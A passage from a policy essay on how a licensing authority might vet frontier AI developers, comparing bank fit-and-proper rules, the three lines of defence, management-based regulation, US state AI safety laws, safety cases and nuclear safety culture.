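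Britain's reasons for cutting back pre-approval are weaker for frontier AI developers. With five to ten such developers in the United States and perhaps ten posts at each, the authority would have 50 to 100 people to assess at first, a small fraction of the number the ECB assesses each year. Delay matters more, since AI companies can release several models in a year. The PRA cut its median decision time for senior managers from 62 days to 28 within a year, which suggests that a well-staffed authority could be reasonably quick. It could also adopt Britain's 12-week rule, which lets an unapproved person fill an unexpected vacancy while the firm prepares an application.

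### Experience, conflicts and time in a young industry

A strict rule requiring ten years' experience in AI would exclude many capable people and favour those who had spent their careers at a few laboratories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would meet it, but much of the field is young. As of December 2026, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is less than ten years old. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and xAI in 2023. One respondent to the PRA warned of a "closed shop" if regulators gave too much weight to previous service as a senior manager, and the danger is greater in a smaller industry.

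Regulators would do better to set experience requirements for each job. The head of security should have defended valuable systems against capable attackers, perhaps at an intelligence agency or a bank. The head of safety testing should understand how evaluations fail. Experience of running a hazardous operation, such as a nuclear plant or an airline, could count for a chief executive even without a background in machine learning. The ECB already accepts academic experience for some non-executive posts, and a similar rule for AI developers would help safety researchers qualify as directors. The ECB's preference for executives who have worked in the industry within the past two years would also suit a field where technical knowledge goes out of date quickly.

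Conflict-of-interest tests need a more basic change. The ECB asks whether a director's interests could harm the bank. An AI executive with a large shareholding usually has the same interests as the company, but these can conflict with the interests of the public, who would bear much of the harm from a rushed release. The authority would therefore have to judge conflicts against the executive's safety duties. EU law already requires banks to pay control staff independently of the results of the businesses they oversee. A similar rule could stop a developer from tying the bonus of its head of safety testing to launches, though it would do little about the conflict created by shares worth tens of millions of dollars.

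The banking rules apply more easily to outside investments. Sam Altman received no equity in OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation but has invested widely in other companies. He held more than 8% of Reddit before it listed its shares in March 2024, and two months after the listing OpenAI agreed to license Reddit's data. The ECB would presume such a stake in a supplier to be material. OpenAI disclosed the shareholding and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it, which is close to what the ECB might have required. An authority would want a complete register of such interests, because the other directors need to know when a colleague should abstain.

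Elon Musk would exceed the European limit on directorships if it applied to xAI. He has long run both Tesla and SpaceX, xAI's parent. The rules would count SpaceX and xAI as one group and Tesla as another, so he would hold two executive directorships, while a director of a large bank may hold only one. Whether an AI authority should copy a hard limit is debatable, but it could at least ask who makes urgent safety decisions when the chief executive is busy elsewhere.

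### The November 2023 dispute at OpenAI

Reputation would be the hardest criterion to apply, because AI executives have no history with a licensing regulator. If a candidate has no convictions or regulatory findings, the ECB considers other facts, including dismissals and credible reports. OpenAI's dispute with its chief executive provides several such facts.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the removal and now said he regretted it. Altman returned within five days. As Smith notes, five of the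 six directors lost their seats.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The new board declared its full confidence in him.

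Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied by pointing to WilmerHale's conclusions. OpenAI has said Altman had no financial interest in the fund. Altman had apologised in March for how he handled a disagreement with a former director who he believed was harming the company. In January 2025 he called the episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included.

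In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people concerned. The testimony establishes what Sutskever alleged and believed at the time, but it is much weaker evidence of the incidents he knew about only from others.

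An authority using the ECB's method could go beyond the public record to decide between these accounts. It could demand WilmerHale's full findings, the memo and the board's correspondence, and interview Toner, Murati and Altman separately. Some of the allegations are narrow enough to check. For example, a document should show what Altman told directors about a particular safety approval and whether that approval existed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used this kind of evidence to find that Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, had acted without integrity. It decided to ban him over a misleading letter Barclays sent about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, more than five years after the letter.

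The result could depend as much on the legal standard as on the facts. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, which is close to the American test, where the regulator must justify removing someone from their job. WilmerHale's conclusion does not settle whether the conduct raised a material doubt, which would be enough for a European regulator to refuse approval. The age of the events would also matter. If the authority treated a dismissal like other adverse findings, it would normally stop counting Altman's in November 2028.

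Conditions on the appointment would only partly solve the problem. The authority could require that directors receive safety approvals directly from the staff who issue them, so that the board relied less on the chief executive's word. But the ECB reserves conditions for defects that are easy to fix, and a lack of candour would be hard to fix. If the authority found one, it would have to refuse the chief executive, and his staff might leave with him, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

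## Judging the board and the company's internal checks

After approving a chief executive, the authority would need to know who could overrule that person in the week before a launch. It would therefore assess the board and the staff responsible for telling the board things the chief executive might prefer to omit. Bank regulators have detailed rules about both. The main American rules are so detailed that the agency that wrote them now wants to exempt most of the banks they cover.

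### What bank rules require

The Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) contain principles that national regulators adapt to their own law. Under these principles a bank's board approves the strategy, helps to decide how much risk the bank will take, and selects the chief executive. Its chair should normally be someone without executive duties. The board should keep records of its decisions, including dissenting opinions, and show them to the supervisor when required. It depends on four bodies for information about risk:

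- A risk committee of the board reviews the bank's risk policies at least once a year. Most of its members should be independent, and its chair should not chair the board or any other committee.
- A chief risk officer runs a department that assesses risks separately from the people who take them. The officer reports directly to the board or its risk committee, can meet them without executives present, and should have no responsibility for revenue and no second job in management.
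- Compliance staff monitor whether the bank obeys the law and its own policies.
- Internal auditors check whether all these controls work. They can see any record in the bank, and their reports go to the board without interference from management.

The board or one of its committees must approve the dismissal of the chief risk officer or the head of internal audit. The bank should also announce the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

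The case of HBOS, a large British bank, shows why dismissals matter and why a duty to explain them helps only if the supervisor is willing to doubt the explanation. Paul Moore, the bank's head of regulatory risk, lost his job in 2004 after warning that it was growing too fast, and a sales manager replaced him. HBOS needed a government rescue in 2008. The bank said an investigation by KPMG, also its auditor, had found no merit in Moore's claims. The regulator knew about the dispute at the time and accepted KPMG's report.

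The American rules come from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Its heightened standards date from 2014 and apply to banks with at least $50 billion of assets. They are stricter than the Basel principles on some points and looser on others. They require only two independent directors, a requirement OpenAI and Anthropic would both easily meet. But the risk department must tell the board or its risk committee about any significant case where the department and the chief executive assess a risk differently. An AI authority should copy this duty.

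### One release, followed through three lines

Regulators call the arrangement the three lines of defence. The first line is the business, which takes the risks and has to manage them. The second is the risk and compliance staff, and the third is internal audit.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model on 1 June. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards if the model can complete five or more of ten simulated attacks on a computer network. The product team, in the first line, runs the test, and the model completes four. The team writes up the result, describes the existing safeguards and proposes to release the model.

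The risk department, in the second line, repeats the test itself with more attempts and better tools, and the model completes six attacks. The chief risk officer concludes that the release needs the extra safeguards, which will take a month to build. The chief executive thinks the second test was unrealistic and wants to keep the date. Under the OCC's rule, the disagreement now has to go to the board. The Basel principles also support delay, since under them a bank should postpone a new product until it has adequate processes for managing the risks.

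Internal audit checks whether the first two lines did their jobs, but has no vote on the release. An auditor might ask whether both teams tested the version that customers would get, whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing the results, and whether the board received the chief risk officer's full memo or only management's summary. The auditor reports the answers to the board's audit committee.

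The authority could check most of this without running its own test. It could establish from the paperwork that two departments had measured independently and that the directors heard about the difference, but not whether four or six was the better measurement.

Some banks let the chief risk officer veto a large loan but not approve one. The Basel Committee explains that an officer who has approved a loan is in an awkward position if the loan later needs criticism. The same reasoning suggests that an AI developer's risk officer should be able to block a release without having to endorse one.

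A team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is also part of the first line, whatever it is called, because it is helping to build the product. A developer with hundreds of safety researchers could still have no second line if they all report to the executive responsible for shipping the model.

### What already binds AI developers

The most specific rules are European. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote a Safety and Security chapter that tells developers of the most advanced models how to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its eighth commitment concerns governance and closely follows the three lines. A signatory must allocate four kinds of responsibility for serious risks:

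- Oversight goes to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Ownership goes to the executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring go to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
- Assurance, meaning an independent check that the other arrangements are adequate, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit.

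A company that follows this allocation in full is presumed to have met the requirement, but it can choose a different suitable allocation. The chapter also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. On risk culture, it asks for leaders who communicate the framework clearly, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and protection for staff who raise concerns. It has no equivalent of the banking rule on dismissing a risk officer, which is a serious gap in an industry where executives can reorganise a safety team at short notice.

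The Code is voluntary. A developer can show that it complies with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model. The signatories that the European Commission (2025) listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act still applies to Meta.

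American law requires less. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance in its published safety framework. The developer must also give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. This gives directors one source of information that the chief executive doesn't select.

### Internal audit and the developers' present arrangements

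Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for the third line in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Schuett wrote that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that developers did not seem to follow ordinary good practice in managing risk. Directors who hear about risk only from management cannot easily discover that risk management is failing. Internal auditors could find the failures, give the board more accurate information about risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

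Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that its benefits depend on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Finding such auditors is probably the hardest of these problems to fix. An accountant can learn to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, but few people can judge whether the tests were any good and are also independent of the teams that designed them. External auditors have the same shortage of expertise and less access. Schuett therefore presents internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be sufficient.

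Developers have adopted parts of the idea. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had internal auditors long before they had frontier models, but mainly to check financial reporting and legal compliance. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company had followed its main procedures. The safety frameworks that developers published in 2025 mostly relied on committees of senior staff. The table describes the arrangements in those versions, but companies revise these documents often, so an authority would need the current text.

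| Developer | Who can stop a release | To whom they report | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; they also inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust | An outside reviewer, on procedure |
| OpenAI | Chief executive, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; also the foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The company's board; the foundation's board | The Safety and Security Committee |
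| Google DeepMind | Councils of senior staff | Google's management | Alphabet's audit and compliance committee, for the group's risks in general |
| Meta | A leadership team from research and product | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's audit and risk committee, for the group's risks in general |
| xAI | No named post | Management | No named auditor; staff can report breaches anonymously |

The committee at OpenAI's foundation has the strongest formal power to restrain the company of any body in the table, but it is also the main reviewer of how well the process works, so it would be reviewing decisions in which it took part. A bank would give that review to auditors who report to a different committee.

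Anthropic's arrangement would break the Basel rule against second jobs. Its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also chief science officer and so helped to lead the research whose risks he was assessing. A reasonable defence is that Kaplan understands the models and has the standing to argue with the chief executive, which an outsider hired from a bank might lack. An authority could accept Kaplan as the first-line executive who owns the risk and ask Anthropic to appoint somebody else to monitor it.

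At Google DeepMind and Meta, the authority would want to know how many hours a year each group's directors spend on frontier models, and whether anyone below the board can reach them without going through management.

### Do these structures reduce losses?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, 2013), which uses an index of the strength of risk management at large American bank holding companies. The index covers, among other things, whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Companies that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to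 the board had better returns in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or elsewhere.

Independent directors have a poorer record. David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos (2012) studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns in the crisis. This was partly because these boards raised more new capital, which hurt existing shareholders but protected creditors. So the result does not show that independent directors made the firms more dangerous to the public. Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz (2012) found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards also did worse in the crisis. A director who is independent of management may still want the risks that shareholders want, and the shareholders of an AI developer may want a launch as much as its executives do.

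All of these studies have trouble establishing cause and effect. A cautious bank is more likely to appoint a powerful risk officer, and it would probably have lost less money than other banks even without one. A bank that has just lost a great deal may also hire a risk officer in response, which makes risk officers look harmful. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced the second problem by comparing each year's risk with the previous year's index, but the effect of a bank's underlying caution is difficult to remove.

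Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel, Joseph Haubrich and Lalitha Naveen found a better test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have both a committee and a chief risk officer. Some companies already had them, and the rest had to add them whether or not they were cautious. The researchers compared changes in risk between these two groups, and between companies just above and just below each threshold. They found no evidence that either a committee or an officer reduced risk.

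An authority should take this study most seriously because it examined companies that were forced to adopt a structure they had not chosen, as a licence condition would force developers to do. However, companies near the thresholds are much smaller than the largest banks, and the years after 2010 contained no crisis that could have shown the value of a good risk officer. Despite these limits, the authority should give a developer very little credit for just having a risk committee. The studies with positive results measured something closer to power, such as the risk officer's pay, seniority and access to the board.

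### The paperwork objection

Critics say these rules produce documents but not much safety, and the OCC now largely agrees. In a proposal published in the Federal Register (2025) on 30 December, it blamed the "extreme prescriptiveness" of its own standards. For example, the standards require internal auditors to keep a complete inventory of a bank's material processes and directors to approve a written programme for developing talent. The OCC proposed raising the asset threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. It also asked whether it should rescind the standards.

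The OCC had not finalised that proposal by early September 2026, and the $50 billion threshold was still in force in late August. The only recent change is a minor one made by OCC and FDIC's *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), which stopped examiners from criticising a bank over its reputation and removed reputation from the standards' list of risks a bank must manage.

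Bank supervision as a whole is moving the same way. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported new standards meant to shift examiners' attention from process and documentation to material financial risks. According to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026), the rule defines harm to a bank's financial condition as damage to its capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, a list that does not include weak management.

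The objection has good historical support. Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer, a risk committee that met about twice a year, and a limit on the total risk it would take. According to the bankruptcy court's examiner, management raised the limit from $2.3 billion for 2006 to $4 billion for 2008 as the firm's positions grew. A developer could similarly raise the thresholds in its safety framework while keeping all its records in order.

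But the OCC can give less weight to process because it can measure a bank's capital and bad loans, which it believes give better warning of failure than meeting minutes do. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is evaluation results, which are much less reliable than a balance sheet. If an AI authority followed the OCC in giving less weight to internal governance, it would depend almost entirely on those results.

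A better response to the objection is to demand fewer documents and examine them more closely. The authority could pick one recent release without warning and trace it through the three lines, as in the example above. It would compare the risk department's first draft with the report the directors received, check whether any threshold changed after the results came in, and interview the people who had argued for delay. With so few frontier developers, its staff could also sit in on some release meetings. Companies would learn to write their drafts for inspectors, and some would have their real arguments by phone, so the authority would probably learn more from the interviews than from the files.

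## Requiring a safety management system and judging whether it works

The risk officer in the example of the simulated network attacks could ask for a delay only because the model had crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. An authority would therefore examine the company's safety management system, which consists of the framework and the procedures around it for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The authority could write these procedures itself or tell each developer to write its own. California, New York and Illinois have all left this to the developers.

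### Why regulators let firms write their own rules

Management-based regulation requires a company to plan and run its own risk controls, without prescribing the controls or the outcome. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in 2003. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) restates the definition and applies it to AI. The company must identify and monitor its risks, adopt procedures to reduce them, document what it changes, and keep its plan up to date. Outsiders may audit the plan.

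Coglianese and Lazer compared management-based regulation with two older kinds of rule. A technology rule specifies which filter a factory must fit, and a performance rule limits what comes out of the chimney. A technology rule works when factories are similar. If they differ but an inspector can measure the smoke, a performance rule is better because each factory can find its own way to comply. Management-based regulation suits cases where risks vary between firms and the regulator can't easily measure the outcome. Coglianese and Starobin (2020) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that it can also be cheaper.

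Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets both conditions. Driverless cars, social media feeds and hiring software fail in different ways, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for one set of tests. Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they target. If a regulator bans race as an input, a model may still discriminate by zip code. Coglianese and Crum want firms to document what a system is for, list how it could fail, test it, correct it and repeat the process. They accept specific rules where the remedy is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line to anyone who asks how to harm themselves.

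Their point about variety is weaker for the few frontier developers, which build similar products by similar methods. A regulator could probably write common rules for them on some matters, such as guarding model weights. The better argument is that the technology changes every few months and the developers understand it better than any official. The condition about measurement clearly holds, because nobody can count the catastrophes a framework has prevented, and evaluation results are an unreliable substitute. This also makes it hard to tell whether a management rule is working.

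### A juice maker's plan, from hazard to audit

In 1996 unpasteurised apple juice from a Californian company, Odwalla, gave about 70 people *E. coli* infections and killed a small child. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration adopted a rule requiring juice processors to use a method called hazard analysis and critical control points, which the food company Pillsbury had developed with NASA to keep astronauts' meals safe. A maker of apple juice would proceed roughly as follows:

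1. It lists the hazards, such as bacteria from apples that fell on the ground, a toxin produced by mould, and broken glass.
2. It finds the steps at which it can control each hazard. For bacteria, this is the heating step.
3. It sets a limit for that step, say 71°C for six seconds.
4. It monitors the limit, with a sensor that records the temperature and a worker who checks the record.
5. It decides in advance what to do if the temperature drops. The worker might hold the batch, heat it again or throw it away, and then look for the cause.
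6. It verifies that the plan works by calibrating the thermometer, reviewing the logs and reassessing the whole plan at least once a year.
7. It keeps records for the government's inspectors.

The FDA does not approve the plan in advance. Inspectors come later, read the plan and the logs, and watch the line.

The rule also sets a numerical standard, which a purely management-based rule would not. The treatment must cut the number of the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to be in the juice by a factor of 100,000. An inspector can therefore object that a plan's heating limit of 50°C is too low, even if the factory has met that limit every day for a year. The FDA could set such a standard because laboratories can count bacteria before and after heating.

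### Evidence that plans reduce harm

The best evidence comes from pollution regulation. Fourteen states had adopted laws requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes in reported releases at about 31,000 manufacturing plants, some subject to such a law and some not. The planning laws reduced releases by roughly 30%, but Bennear could no longer detect an effect after about six years.

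Several of these laws, including the one in Massachusetts, required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from making managers look for savings they had missed. That would also explain why the effect faded, since a factory makes the cheap improvements first. Alternatively, later plans may have been copies of earlier ones with a new date. The study can't separate these explanations, but either would give an AI authority reason to inspect an old safety management system at least as closely as a new one.

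The figures also come from the factories themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 had a significant effect on toxic releases too. But the working-paper version warns that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Bennear later estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts might reflect factories that had dropped below the reporting threshold. An AI authority that judged developers by the number of incidents they reported would have the same problem, because a company with a better system for noticing incidents would look worse.

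For food, Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett, who estimated from illness records that the juice rule prevented about 500 illnesses a year. This is encouraging, but the rule combined a management plan with the 100,000-fold standard, so it is hard to know how much the plan contributed. Some companies had also begun to pasteurise after the 1996 outbreak, without waiting for the rule.

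Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may only "go through the motions" unless somebody keeps checking. BP's plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which federal regulators had approved before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, listed walruses among the local wildlife to protect, although none live in the Gulf. The plan also gave contact details for a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. Other oil companies had used the same contractor, so their plans were very similar, and some also listed walruses. Any careful reader would have noticed these errors, so a regulator can catch the worst paperwork with fairly little effort if its staff read what companies send.

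All this evidence concerns harms that happen often enough to count. A researcher couldn't repeat Bennear's comparison for AI catastrophes, because there are only a few developers and there may be no catastrophes to compare. The case for management-based regulation of frontier AI therefore depends on an analogy with more common risks. That analogy gives some reason to expect an early improvement, but very little reason to expect it to last without inspection.

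### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three state laws are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Their main duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

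| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the developer writes | How it "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| What it publishes | The framework, any material change with reasons, and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
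| What it sends the state | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a statement of ownership every two years | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a yearly statement of ownership |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

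The texts are so similar because the later laws borrowed from California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York replaced much of its text with California's. An early version of the New York bill required outside audits. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

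The ten subjects match much of the juice maker's plan. The developer must describe how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, which corresponds to the hazard analysis and the limits. It must also describe its safeguards, incident response and internal governance. Other subjects include model weight security, the use of outside testers, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

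None of the three laws contains anything like the 100,000-fold standard. All three use the word "adequacy" only in requiring the developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The developer must also describe its approach to national and international standards, but it doesn't have to adopt any particular one.

New York and Illinois also have a requirement that is a little like a licence. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. In New York, developers file the statement with an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also charters state banks and so has long experience of vetting owners. But the Act gives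 the office no grounds for refusing an owner, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees the developer owes. A licensing authority could use the list to start its own investigation of who controls the company.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two laws, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in either. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract experts in frontier model safety. It gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict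 note-taking.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The report must explain any material deviation. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to implement the framework and given them real power. A licensing authority would find this assessment of management the most useful part.

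### Full compliance with a weak framework

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes two kinds of assurance that are easy to confuse in an audit. Compliance assurance means checking whether a developer follows its published framework, while adequacy assurance means checking whether the framework is good enough. ARI would judge adequacy against minimum federal standards.

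Suppose two developers in Illinois each build a model that completes six of ten simulated attacks on a computer network. Both have published frameworks covering all ten subjects, but with different promises.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for extra safeguards | Nine attacks | Four attacks |
| What the framework requires at six | Nothing further | Extra safeguards, which two outside teams must test before release |
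| What the developer does | Releases the model | Adds the safeguards, but releases the model two days before the second team finishes |
| What the auditor finds | Full compliance | A material deviation |
| Possible penalty | None | Up to $1 million |

Developer B's model is almost certainly the safer of the two, since it has extra safeguards and one outside team has finished testing them. Yet B gets the worse audit and may have to pay a penalty, so its lawyers will probably suggest a less demanding framework next year. B could drop the second outside team from its framework before the next release, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the three laws sets a standard for the justification.

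The auditor in Illinois could do little about Developer A, because the Act calls for recommendations on how a developer can improve its processes "for ensuring compliance", and A already complies fully. The attorney general might have a better chance of acting, because all three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If A announced that its model posed no serious danger when its own staff had concluded otherwise, it could be breaking these laws. But A could avoid this by not making the announcement, and the laws protect statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

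Massachusetts let factories put ambitious ideas in their pollution plans without having to carry them out, which gave them less reason to be timid. AI laws could do the same, but a framework would then be little more than a statement of intentions, and several critics already accuse developers of ignoring their frameworks. A licensing authority could still require developers to comply but give them less incentive to promise less. It would grade the framework's strength separately and treat a small, promptly reported lapse from a strict framework more leniently than perfect compliance with a weak one.

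### Deciding whether a framework is good enough

Regulators would normally keep the power to judge whether a safety management system works. Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* describes management-based regulation as directing organisations to regulate themselves while the government reserves the power to oversee "the adequacy of this internal management". California and Illinois have adopted self-regulation with little of this government oversight.

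New York is harder to classify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking and enforcement powers broad. The Act lets the office write rules to implement it and consider further reporting requirements. Because a framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail", the office could probably object to a vague one. It would have a much weaker case against Developer A, because A's threshold of nine is clear. If the office tried to impose a lower threshold by rule, A would have a good argument that the legislature required only disclosure.

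The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most advanced models to reduce serious risks as well as document them. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would also have had verifiers assess the largest developers' frameworks.

ARI proposes a full adequacy test. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every framework, covering weapons, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The developer would have to explain why its tests were sufficient and name an officer responsible for the framework. Government examiners would then check both compliance and adequacy. They would work inside each developer, in teams modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks. Private verifiers might later take over some of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy. If the regulator and a developer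 disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model or its release would stop until they resolved the disagreement.

One objection is that governments turn to management-based regulation because they know less than the companies do, and a regulator that cannot write good technical rules may not be able to recognise a good framework either. ARI proposes that the regulator draw on developers' published commitments, independent research and the government's testing centre, and raise the minimum as the science improves. This should work well for obvious gaps, such as a framework that omits loss of control, but it is less convincing for a number like A's threshold. ARI also says that no new standard may reduce the public's safety margin, but nobody yet knows how to measure that margin for an AI model.

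A regulator can judge adequacy without a complete rulebook, as Britain's does for offshore oil. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, the government required each operator to write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that it had controlled the major hazards. The operator may not run the installation until the regulator accepts the case. Coglianese and Crum suggest that, for AI systems with a bad record, a regulator might similarly approve the firm's management plan and periodically review its operation. A licensing authority could require a safety case from every frontier developer from the start. Developer A would then have to explain why eight successful attacks out of ten were acceptable.

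Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and an independent adviser had supported it. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The adviser had failed to read important reports. An AI authority could reduce this danger by having its own staff look for flaws in the safety case, and by asking the developer what evidence would have led it to conclude that its system was unsafe.

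The authority could do some of this work without new tests of a model. There are so few developers that it could compare all their frameworks. If most required extra safeguards at four or five attacks, A would have to explain why its threshold is nine. Staff could also check whether each threshold leads to a specific action by a named person. They could run a drill in which a cooperating tester enters an alarming but invented result, and measure how long the result takes to reach someone who can stop the release.

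A drill would show whether the system responds to a bad result, but not whether the developer's real tests can produce one when the model is dangerous. Comparing frameworks would not help if every developer had set its threshold too high. The juice inspector can answer the equivalent question with a thermometer and a laboratory. For an AI developer, somebody needs evaluation results to find out what a model that completes six simulated attacks can do to a real network.

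## Inspecting safety culture, as nuclear regulators do

A safety management system works only if the people who notice a problem report it and their managers act on the report. Both depend on safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine whether people in an organisation put safety first when it conflicts with other goals. The EU's Code of Practice calls for AI developers to have a healthy risk culture, but regulators have almost no experience of inspecting one at an AI company. Nuclear regulators have worked on how to inspect safety culture since the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took this work more seriously after 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large hole in the lid of their reactor.

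### What happened at Davis-Besse

The cooling water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. Metal tubes called nozzles carry the control rods through the reactor's thick steel lid. If a nozzle cracks, water leaks out and leaves acid on the lid. The trouble at Davis-Besse built up over more than a decade:

- In 1990 engineers proposed cutting larger openings in the structure around the lid, so that workers could inspect and clean all of it. Managers kept postponing the job and had still not done it in 2002.
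- In 1996 an engineer reported that workers had left some boric acid on the lid because they could not reach it.
- From 1999 rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors. Staff eventually had to change the filters every day or two.
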